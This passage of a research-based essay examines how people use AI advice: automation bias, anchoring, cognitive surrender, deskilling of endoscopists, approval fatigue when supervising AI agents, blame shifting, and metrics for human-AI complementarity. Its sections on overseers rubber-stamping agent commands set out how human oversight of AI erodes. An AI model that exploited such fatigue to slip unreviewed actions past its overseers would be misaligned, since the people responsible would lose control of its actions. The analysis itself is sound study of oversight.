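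The trial shows that trained doctors can follow bad advice even when they don't have to look at it. It can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT, because every participant had access to it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that compared decisions made with and without AI support. Correct support greatly improved their decisions, while wrong support made them less accurate than they were unaided. Whether AI support helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious those errors are.

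### Ignoring good advice

People can also lose accuracy by staying too close to their own view. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians' answers therefore missed most of what the model could have contributed, although some physicians may not have known how to use it well.

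*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later randomised trial with better results. Physicians with access to a chatbot outperformed colleagues without one on several patient-care tasks, and also spent more time on the cases.

One explanation for ignoring good advice is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's.

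Other researchers have found the opposite, which they call algorithm appreciation. In a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received advice. The same advice had an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did.

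Studies finding that people favour algorithmic advice (appreciation) and studies finding that they resist it (aversion) are compatible because they examine different situations. People tend to favour the advice when they are estimating something with a definite answer and have not seen the algorithm fail. They are more likely to resist it after seeing it make a mistake, or when accepting it means giving up their own opinion on something they consider themselves expert in. Sometimes the source makes little difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people stated a belief, received identical advice labelled as human or AI, and stated the belief again. They changed their minds to a similar extent under both labels.

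People may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. In a study published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands with simulated public-sector decisions. In one sample, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find the effect among 1,345 civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, but the experiment could not establish that.

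Selective adherence is a particular problem for human review because an average weight of advice can hide it. Suppose a manager moves 0.9 of the way towards unfavourable scores for one ethnic group but only 0.1 of the way for another. If the groups are the same size, the average is an unremarkable 0.5, even though the manager's decisions are more discriminatory than the scores.

### Seeing the advice first

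The doctor in the opening example formed her own estimate before she looked at the software. If she had seen the score first, she would have had no independent starting point, and her estimate might have stayed close to the score. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 per cent when it had stopped at 65.

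Unlike a random number, a risk score contains information, so doctors are justified in adjusting their judgement somewhat towards it. But a doctor who has already seen the score may look for signs that fit it, and then treat those signs as independent confirmation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when an explanation came first.

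Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted its assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians with PreA from those of physicians without it, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, although a general comparison of notes could miss an influence on a few difficult cases.

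Anchoring also makes the weight of advice harder to interpret. To calculate it, researchers have to ask participants for a first estimate, which gives them an opinion of their own to defend. Researchers may therefore find less influence than the same advice would have in a workplace where it appears straight away. Some designers deliberately use this effect by hiding the advice until the user has answered.

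### Confidence and "I don't know"

Advice can affect whether people work out a conclusion for themselves. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking the problem through. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and they did on more than half of the trials. The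 chatbot had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

These figures fit cognitive surrender, but they would also fit people who thought carefully and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. If the two effects stayed the same size, a chatbot would still raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. One that was right 90 per cent of the time would raise it by 21 percentage points. More worryingly, using the chatbot made people more confident even when they got the answer wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the harm from wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, as were those who scored lower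 on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

Marcoccia and colleagues studied the choice to give no answer, which Shaw and Nave had not measured. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked these questions because the study's language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know.

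In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could ask for the AI's answer. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In another experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experimental groups with no money at stake, people with AI answered correctly 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those without it, so some people with AI must have abandoned an answer they knew or would have guessed.

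Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the result, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants could reasonably expect good advice, because they did not know how the questions had been chosen and chatbots answer many film questions correctly. The researchers found that several newer models often got all but the hardest of these six questions right. They also say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually correct.

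The effect of money is better evidence that people could have been more careful. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". When advice appeared automatically, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent, although the advice was no better. The researchers did not record whether people looked answers up elsewhere, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the stakes made no difference to accuracy among people without AI in the same experiment. Even with money at stake, participants with advice said "I don't know" only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those without it.

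AI advice can raise people's confidence even when they make little use of it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive advice from generative AI became more confident both in themselves and in the AI. This increase depended more on seeing the advice than on how much they relied on it. The advice also made them more accurate overall, so some of the extra confidence was justified. For anyone supervising such a system, a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked its output.

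### What explanations add

Explaining how a system reached its recommendation often doesn't stop people from following wrong advice. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

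A simple calculation shows why. Suppose checking a recommendation costs effort *c*, the user thinks it has a probability *q* of being wrong, and catching an error would save a loss of *L*. Checking is worthwhile when:

*c* < *qL*

An explanation can help by making a recommendation easier to check. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord must give two months' notice and quotes the clause, the tenant can find it in the lease within a minute. But giving reasons can also make a recommendation sound more credible. If the reasons are as fluent for wrong advice as for right advice, the user will think errors are less likely and check less, even though the advice is wrong just as often.

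In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI by having 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking took about as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to use the explanations. Many explanations from medical AI also save little work. A heat map can show which part of a scan affected a prediction, but the doctor still has to decide whether that part shows disease.

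Users also need enough knowledge to notice when an AI gives a bad reason. Columbia DBMI describes physicians using an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to let the explanation replace their thinking. Even physicians can use it as a check only if they have already formed a view.

Telling people how reliable a particular recommendation is may help them more than giving them an argument for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with errors the researchers had planted. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and coloured traffic light based on three other language models' ratings. This group scored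 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the errors were planted, the three models were not particularly likely to make them too. In ordinary use, language models may make some of the same mistakes, and the traffic light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

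## What repeated use does to skill, attention and responsibility

Most experiments on AI advice last an hour or two, which is too short to show how a doctor might change after working with the same risk score for years. She may lose practice at judging patients without it, and look less closely at a number that is nearly always right. She may also learn that colleagues forgive a mistake more easily when she followed the software.

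### The practice that automation takes away

The best-known account of how automation weakens skill, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the human operator to watch the computer and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice an operator needs for both tasks.

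An operator needs manual skill to take over from the computer. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the plant's output moves smoothly to the new level, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the computer may be a novice again. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and that takes more skill than running the plant normally.

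Stepping in also requires knowledge of how the plant works and what it is doing at that moment. People recall most easily what they use often, and someone whose job is only to watch rarely uses what they know. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in within a minute doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running the plants by hand. Hospitals could face the same problem. When a risk score looks wrong, a doctor who trained with it has less experience of unaided judgment to draw on than a consultant who judged thousands of patients before it was introduced.

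Doctors who use a score still make every decision, so they get more practice than an operator who watches a computer run a plant. But they gain little from that practice if they mostly accept the score. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She relied on earlier studies of operators and on general findings about memory and attention, and did not measure how fast skills decline. Her argument is most convincing where people have to act quickly and alone, whereas a doctor who doubts a score can often ask a colleague.

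### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The most direct evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

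Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

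Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took,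 which might have helped to show whether thoroughness had changed. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were high partly by luck. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

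A further reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before its introduction. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse at detecting adenomas themselves that AI did not make up the loss, or something else, such as a change in the patients, had lowered the rate both with and without AI. If the first explanation is right, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose own detection had already declined because of AI.

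Even if the decline was real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

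| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower in the last phase, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. That range is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

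Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A decline caused by AI might therefore disappear once doctors stop using it. AI also may not have improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, in which case they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

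The timing explanation fits less well with a Japanese study. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations at one centre, where half of the rooms had the software throughout. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. As in Norway, though, ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss of skill. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. The Polish result justifies a randomised trial but is too weak to support a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

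Patients may still benefit while the software is running. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at sites that received the software and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that the software could hide trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it. A hospital therefore has to consider how often its doctors will work without the software and how soon they would notice if it began to fail.

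### Learning a system's bias

People may also learn a system's mistakes through long use. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, published in Nature Human Behaviour in December 2024. In one experiment, participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The sets of faces were balanced, but participants chose "more sad" about 53 per cent of the time.

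Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it labelled about 65 per cent of the sets as more sad. A network can amplify a small bias because choosing the more common answer in doubtful cases improves its match with the training data. Finally, new participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over many rounds, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also shifted towards "more sad". Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not shift in this way.

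The same process can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their own estimates became more biased when they worked with a biased algorithm and more accurate when they worked with an accurate one. The trainee dermatologists benefited similarly when they learned from software to look at the skin around a lesion.

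These experiments were short and tested quick judgements, so they don't show how far a doctor's judgement would move over several years. Doctors also often find out what happened to their patients, which may correct any drift. But the results raise a problem for anyone who relies on experienced staff to check a system. If doctors who have used a risk score for years increasingly agree with it, the score may be good, or they may have learned its bias. To tell which, a manager would need to compare the score with patients' outcomes, or with the judgement of doctors who haven't used it.

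### Rare errors and routine approvals

Even a skilled overseer has to keep paying attention. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because, as Bainbridge observes, people can copy numbers without taking them in.

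People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

Part of this is sound reasoning. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd in a system's output. If half of all outputs are wrong, the odds of an error were 1 to 1 before she looked. If one in a hundred is wrong, they were 1 to 99, so she needs evidence 99 times as strong to be equally suspicious. But people who rarely find errors also tend to stop looking sooner, so they miss the evidence.

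A more accurate system can still leave fewer undetected errors overall. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to someone checking AI output, a system that was wrong half the time would leave 35 undetected errors in every 1,000 outputs, and one that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would leave three. But with the more accurate system, the person would catch only seven errors in every 1,000 outputs and miss almost a third of those that occurred, which is poor protection if the remaining errors are the most serious ones.

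The way a system gives help may affect how much attention people keep paying. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people relied more on a system over time when it gave direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but can't show how much it matters. Spatola adds that time pressure and productivity targets can make it reasonable for an official to accept what the system produces.

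Requests for permission combine these problems. Suppose the programmer with the AI agent receives 150 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Reading each one carefully for 40 seconds would take 100 minutes, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Clicking "approve" lets the work continue, while refusing means working out what to do instead. After several weeks without a problem, the programmer has good reason to expect the next request to be harmless too. Approving then becomes a habit, and the programmer can easily miss a command that deletes a database because it looks much like the hundred requests before it.

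Developers call this approval fatigue, and hospitals have long had a similar problem with alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues published a study of 112 clinicians whose software displayed reminders during patient visits. With each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Clinicians tend to dismiss alerts while programmers tend to approve requests, but both habits let them get on with their work.

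### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns into a general argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that testing before release is not enough because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so someone has to supervise it as it works. That person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than the user can read them, while the user gets less practice at the task and understands less of what the agent is doing. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage is greatest in rare and unfamiliar situations, where people most need to intervene.

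Their paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. The evidence supports several steps of the argument. They describe research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite programmers' reports of boredom and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot. They infer that these effects add up over months and leave people less able to oversee agents. To show that, researchers would need to test the same overseers repeatedly, preferably alongside a group that worked without agents.

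The conclusion also fails to distinguish supervising a task from no longer doing it. An editor who reads drafts critically stays good at judging prose, and a programmer who examines an agent's code line by line practises a skill that oversight needs. Someone who approves work without reading it gets no such practice. The evidence therefore fits a narrower claim, that passive oversight weakens overseers' skills. If that claim is right, an organisation could preserve those skills by changing how overseers work, without giving up agents.

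Mitchell and colleagues discuss three opposing views, one of which is that the effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Reports from people who have used agents for a year or two can't show what will happen after ten years.

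Others think better explanations and records of the agent's actions will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that users need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no display can stop them getting tired over a long session. A third group expects human oversight to become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that one common training method depends on ratings from the same users, who tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

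### Who takes the blame

An overseer who has lost skill or attention often remains fully responsible formally. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A person with only limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

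One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, which public accounts concentrated on. Elish argues that airlines and manufacturers had created a job in which pilots seldom practised this kind of manual flying, much as Bainbridge had warned.

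The same problem arose in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for its weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. She was at fault, but her job had been to watch a car that rarely needed her. Elish's idea is useful for asking who else contributed to a failure. Since it comes from a few prominent cases, we can't use it to estimate how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

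People who expect blame may change their decisions to avoid it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines this among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already saw a computer-generated score for each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation to be lenient and not require money bail, but only for defendants whose scores were below a fixed cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023).

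This change made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Lenient decisions became 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the cut-off, so a rate of 30 in every 100 such cases, for example, would rise to about 39 to 42. Judges already had the risk scores, so Albright reasoned that the new recommendations should have had no effect if they influenced judges only by telling them how risky a defendant was.

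Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. Suppose a defendant has a probability *p* of misconduct if released without money bail. Let *B* be the blame the judge would then face, and *H* the cost, in the judge's eyes, of requiring money bail. The judge will be lenient when *pB* is smaller than *H*, which means when:

*p* < *H* / *B*

If *B* is four times *H*, the judge is lenient up to a risk of 25 per cent. If an official recommendation to be lenient reduces the blame to three times *H*, the limit rises to 33 per cent. A defendant with a risk of 30 per cent now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

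Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it saved effort or because they took it as a sign of what lawmakers wanted, so Albright describes the results as "consistent with" reduced liability. In a later abstract, Albright refers more broadly to a change in the cost of certain decisions. The design does show that a recommendation can change decisions when judges already know the prediction behind it. In an earlier presentation, Albright also reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

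Elish describes cases where people take the blame for a system's failure, while Albright describes how a system's recommendation shields people from blame. Either can happen, depending on what others can see afterwards. A Kentucky judge who followed an official recommendation could point to it if the defendant was arrested again. The pilots of flight 447 had no recommendation to cite, because the autopilot had disconnected and the last recorded actions were their own.

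A hospital can create the same incentive without intending to. If doctors have to write a justification when they override the risk score but not when they follow it, they will learn that following it is safer for them. Over the years, they may then agree with the score more often even if they don't trust it more.

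## How to evaluate a person and a system deciding together

A hospital that is thinking of buying a risk score will usually ask how accurate it is. The supplier's answer describes the software working alone, whereas on the ward a doctor reads the score and then decides. The quality of her decisions depends on what she does when the score is right and what she does when it is wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the share of those cases in which the person using it also decides correctly, and *r* the share of the system's errors that the person puts right. Then:

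accuracy together = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The supplier can report only *a*. *c* and *r* depend on the doctor and the ward: whether she forms a view before she sees the score, how often she and the software make the same errors, how much attention she has left late in a night shift, and whether following the score protects her from blame.

A more accurate system can lead to worse decisions if the person using it becomes less likely to catch its errors. Suppose the software is right in 85 per cent of cases, and the doctor decides correctly in 94 per cent of those and catches 27 per cent of the software's errors. Together they are right 84 per cent of the time. An update then raises the software's accuracy to 88 per cent. Because errors are now rarer, the doctor checks less carefully and catches only 5 per cent of them. If nothing else changes, together they are now right about 83 per cent of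 the time.

### Three comparisons

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts and separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and how its recommendations affect judges' decisions. To answer all three, an evaluator has to compare the person alone, the system alone and the two together, on the same kind of cases and with the same definition of a correct decision.

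Suppose an evaluator does this for 1,000 patients whom a doctor must either transfer to intensive care or keep on the ward. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| | Doctor alone | Software alone | Doctor with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right (850 cases) | 710 | 850 | 800 |
| Software wrong (150 cases) | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 | 850 | 840 |

The doctor makes 40 more correct decisions with the software than without it, but the software alone would have made ten more than the doctor and software together.

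The change in the totals combines two larger, opposite effects. When the software is right, its support raises the number of correct decisions from 710 to 800, a gain of 90. When it is wrong, the number falls from 90 to 40, a loss of 50 decisions that the doctor would have got right by herself. If each lost decision does more than 1.8 times as much harm as each gained decision prevents, the hospital would be better off without the software, even though it makes the doctor more accurate. That could happen if the software tends to fail on unusual patients who deteriorate quickly.

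The table also shows how much room there is for improvement. The doctor and the software are both right in 710 cases, only the software is right in 140, only the doctor is right in 90, and both are wrong in 60. A doctor who always knew when to follow the software and when to keep their own answer would be right in 940 of the 1,000 cases.

### Complementarity and reliance

Complementarity is the case in which person and system together do better than either alone:

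accuracy together > max(accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the system alone)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and distinguishes it from augmentation, which requires only that the person and the system together do better than the person alone. The example shows augmentation without complementarity.

Which test matters depends on the choice the hospital faces. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the hospital cannot use the software alone, and augmentation is a good reason to buy it. But if a company claims that human review makes an accurate system safer, it has to show that reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, by comparing the reviewed decisions with those of the system alone. Neither test accounts for cost, or for whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients.

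Researchers also measure how people use advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, and researchers usually measure it as they do the weight of advice, by comparing a person's answers before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for four common measures. The table below applies them to the 1,000 cases, assuming that the doctor's unaided decisions are her first answers and that she never changes an answer the software agrees with.

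| Measure | Formula | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions | 910/1,000 = 0.91 | Whether the person would have agreed anyway |
| Switch fraction | switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 140/230 = 0.61 | Whether switching was right |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the advice was right | 90/140 = 0.64 | What the person does with wrong advice |
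| Relative self-reliance | correct first answers kept ÷ cases where only the first answer was right | 40/90 = 0.44 | What the person does with right advice |

The switch fraction measures for choices roughly what the weight of advice measures for estimates.

A doctor who always defers to the software scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a doctor who never defers scores the reverse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats appropriate reliance as two requirements, which researchers often measure separately.

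Adding the two scores gives a simple test of judgement. Someone who settles every disagreement by tossing a weighted coin gives way with probability *q* whether or not the advice is right. On average, that person scores *q* on relative AI reliance and 1 − *q* on relative self-reliance, which add up to 1. The doctor's scores add up to 1.09, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling which disagreements to concede. If she had given way equally often but at random, she would still have been right about 830 times. About three-quarters of her improvement therefore comes from deferring to an adviser that is right more often than she is, and the rest comes from knowing when to defer.

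None of these measures captures the 60 cases in which the doctor and the software make the same mistake, because she has no reason to switch. The measures also depend on hindsight. A doctor acts sensibly if she follows advice that is right 95 per cent of the time and sees no sign that this patient is different. Yet if the advice turns out to be wrong, she still counts as having over-relied on it.

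### When combinations help

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers to find out how often people and AI do better together. They kept 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting results for people alone, AI alone and both together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, covered 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. To pool results measured on different scales, they expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

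People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experiments showed augmentation but no complementarity, as in the 1,000-case example.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

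Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the contrast also comes from comparing the combination with whichever of the two is better alone. A person who is better than the AI can beat that baseline by using any useful advice well, but a person who is worse has to recognise at least some of the AI's mistakes.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as they do in most decision support. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 measured effects and could have been due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference overall.

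In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but very uncertain, so this alternative remains mostly untested in this collection.

The average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital, because results varied widely and most of the experiments used tasks that researchers had built themselves. The baseline for the combination is also slightly too high. It is the score of the person alone or the system alone, whichever was better, and the winner of a noisy comparison has probably had some luck.

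The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate today's language models, but at least one more recent result with such a model is similar. In the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analysed, people using GPT-4o were far more accurate than people alone, but less accurate than GPT-4o alone. If this pattern is general, people will reduce the accuracy of AI on more and more tasks as it improves, unless they become better at recognising its mistakes.

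### A bail score and the outcomes nobody sees

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. In a court or a hospital, people often can't find out whether a decision was right, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. Researchers dealt with this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

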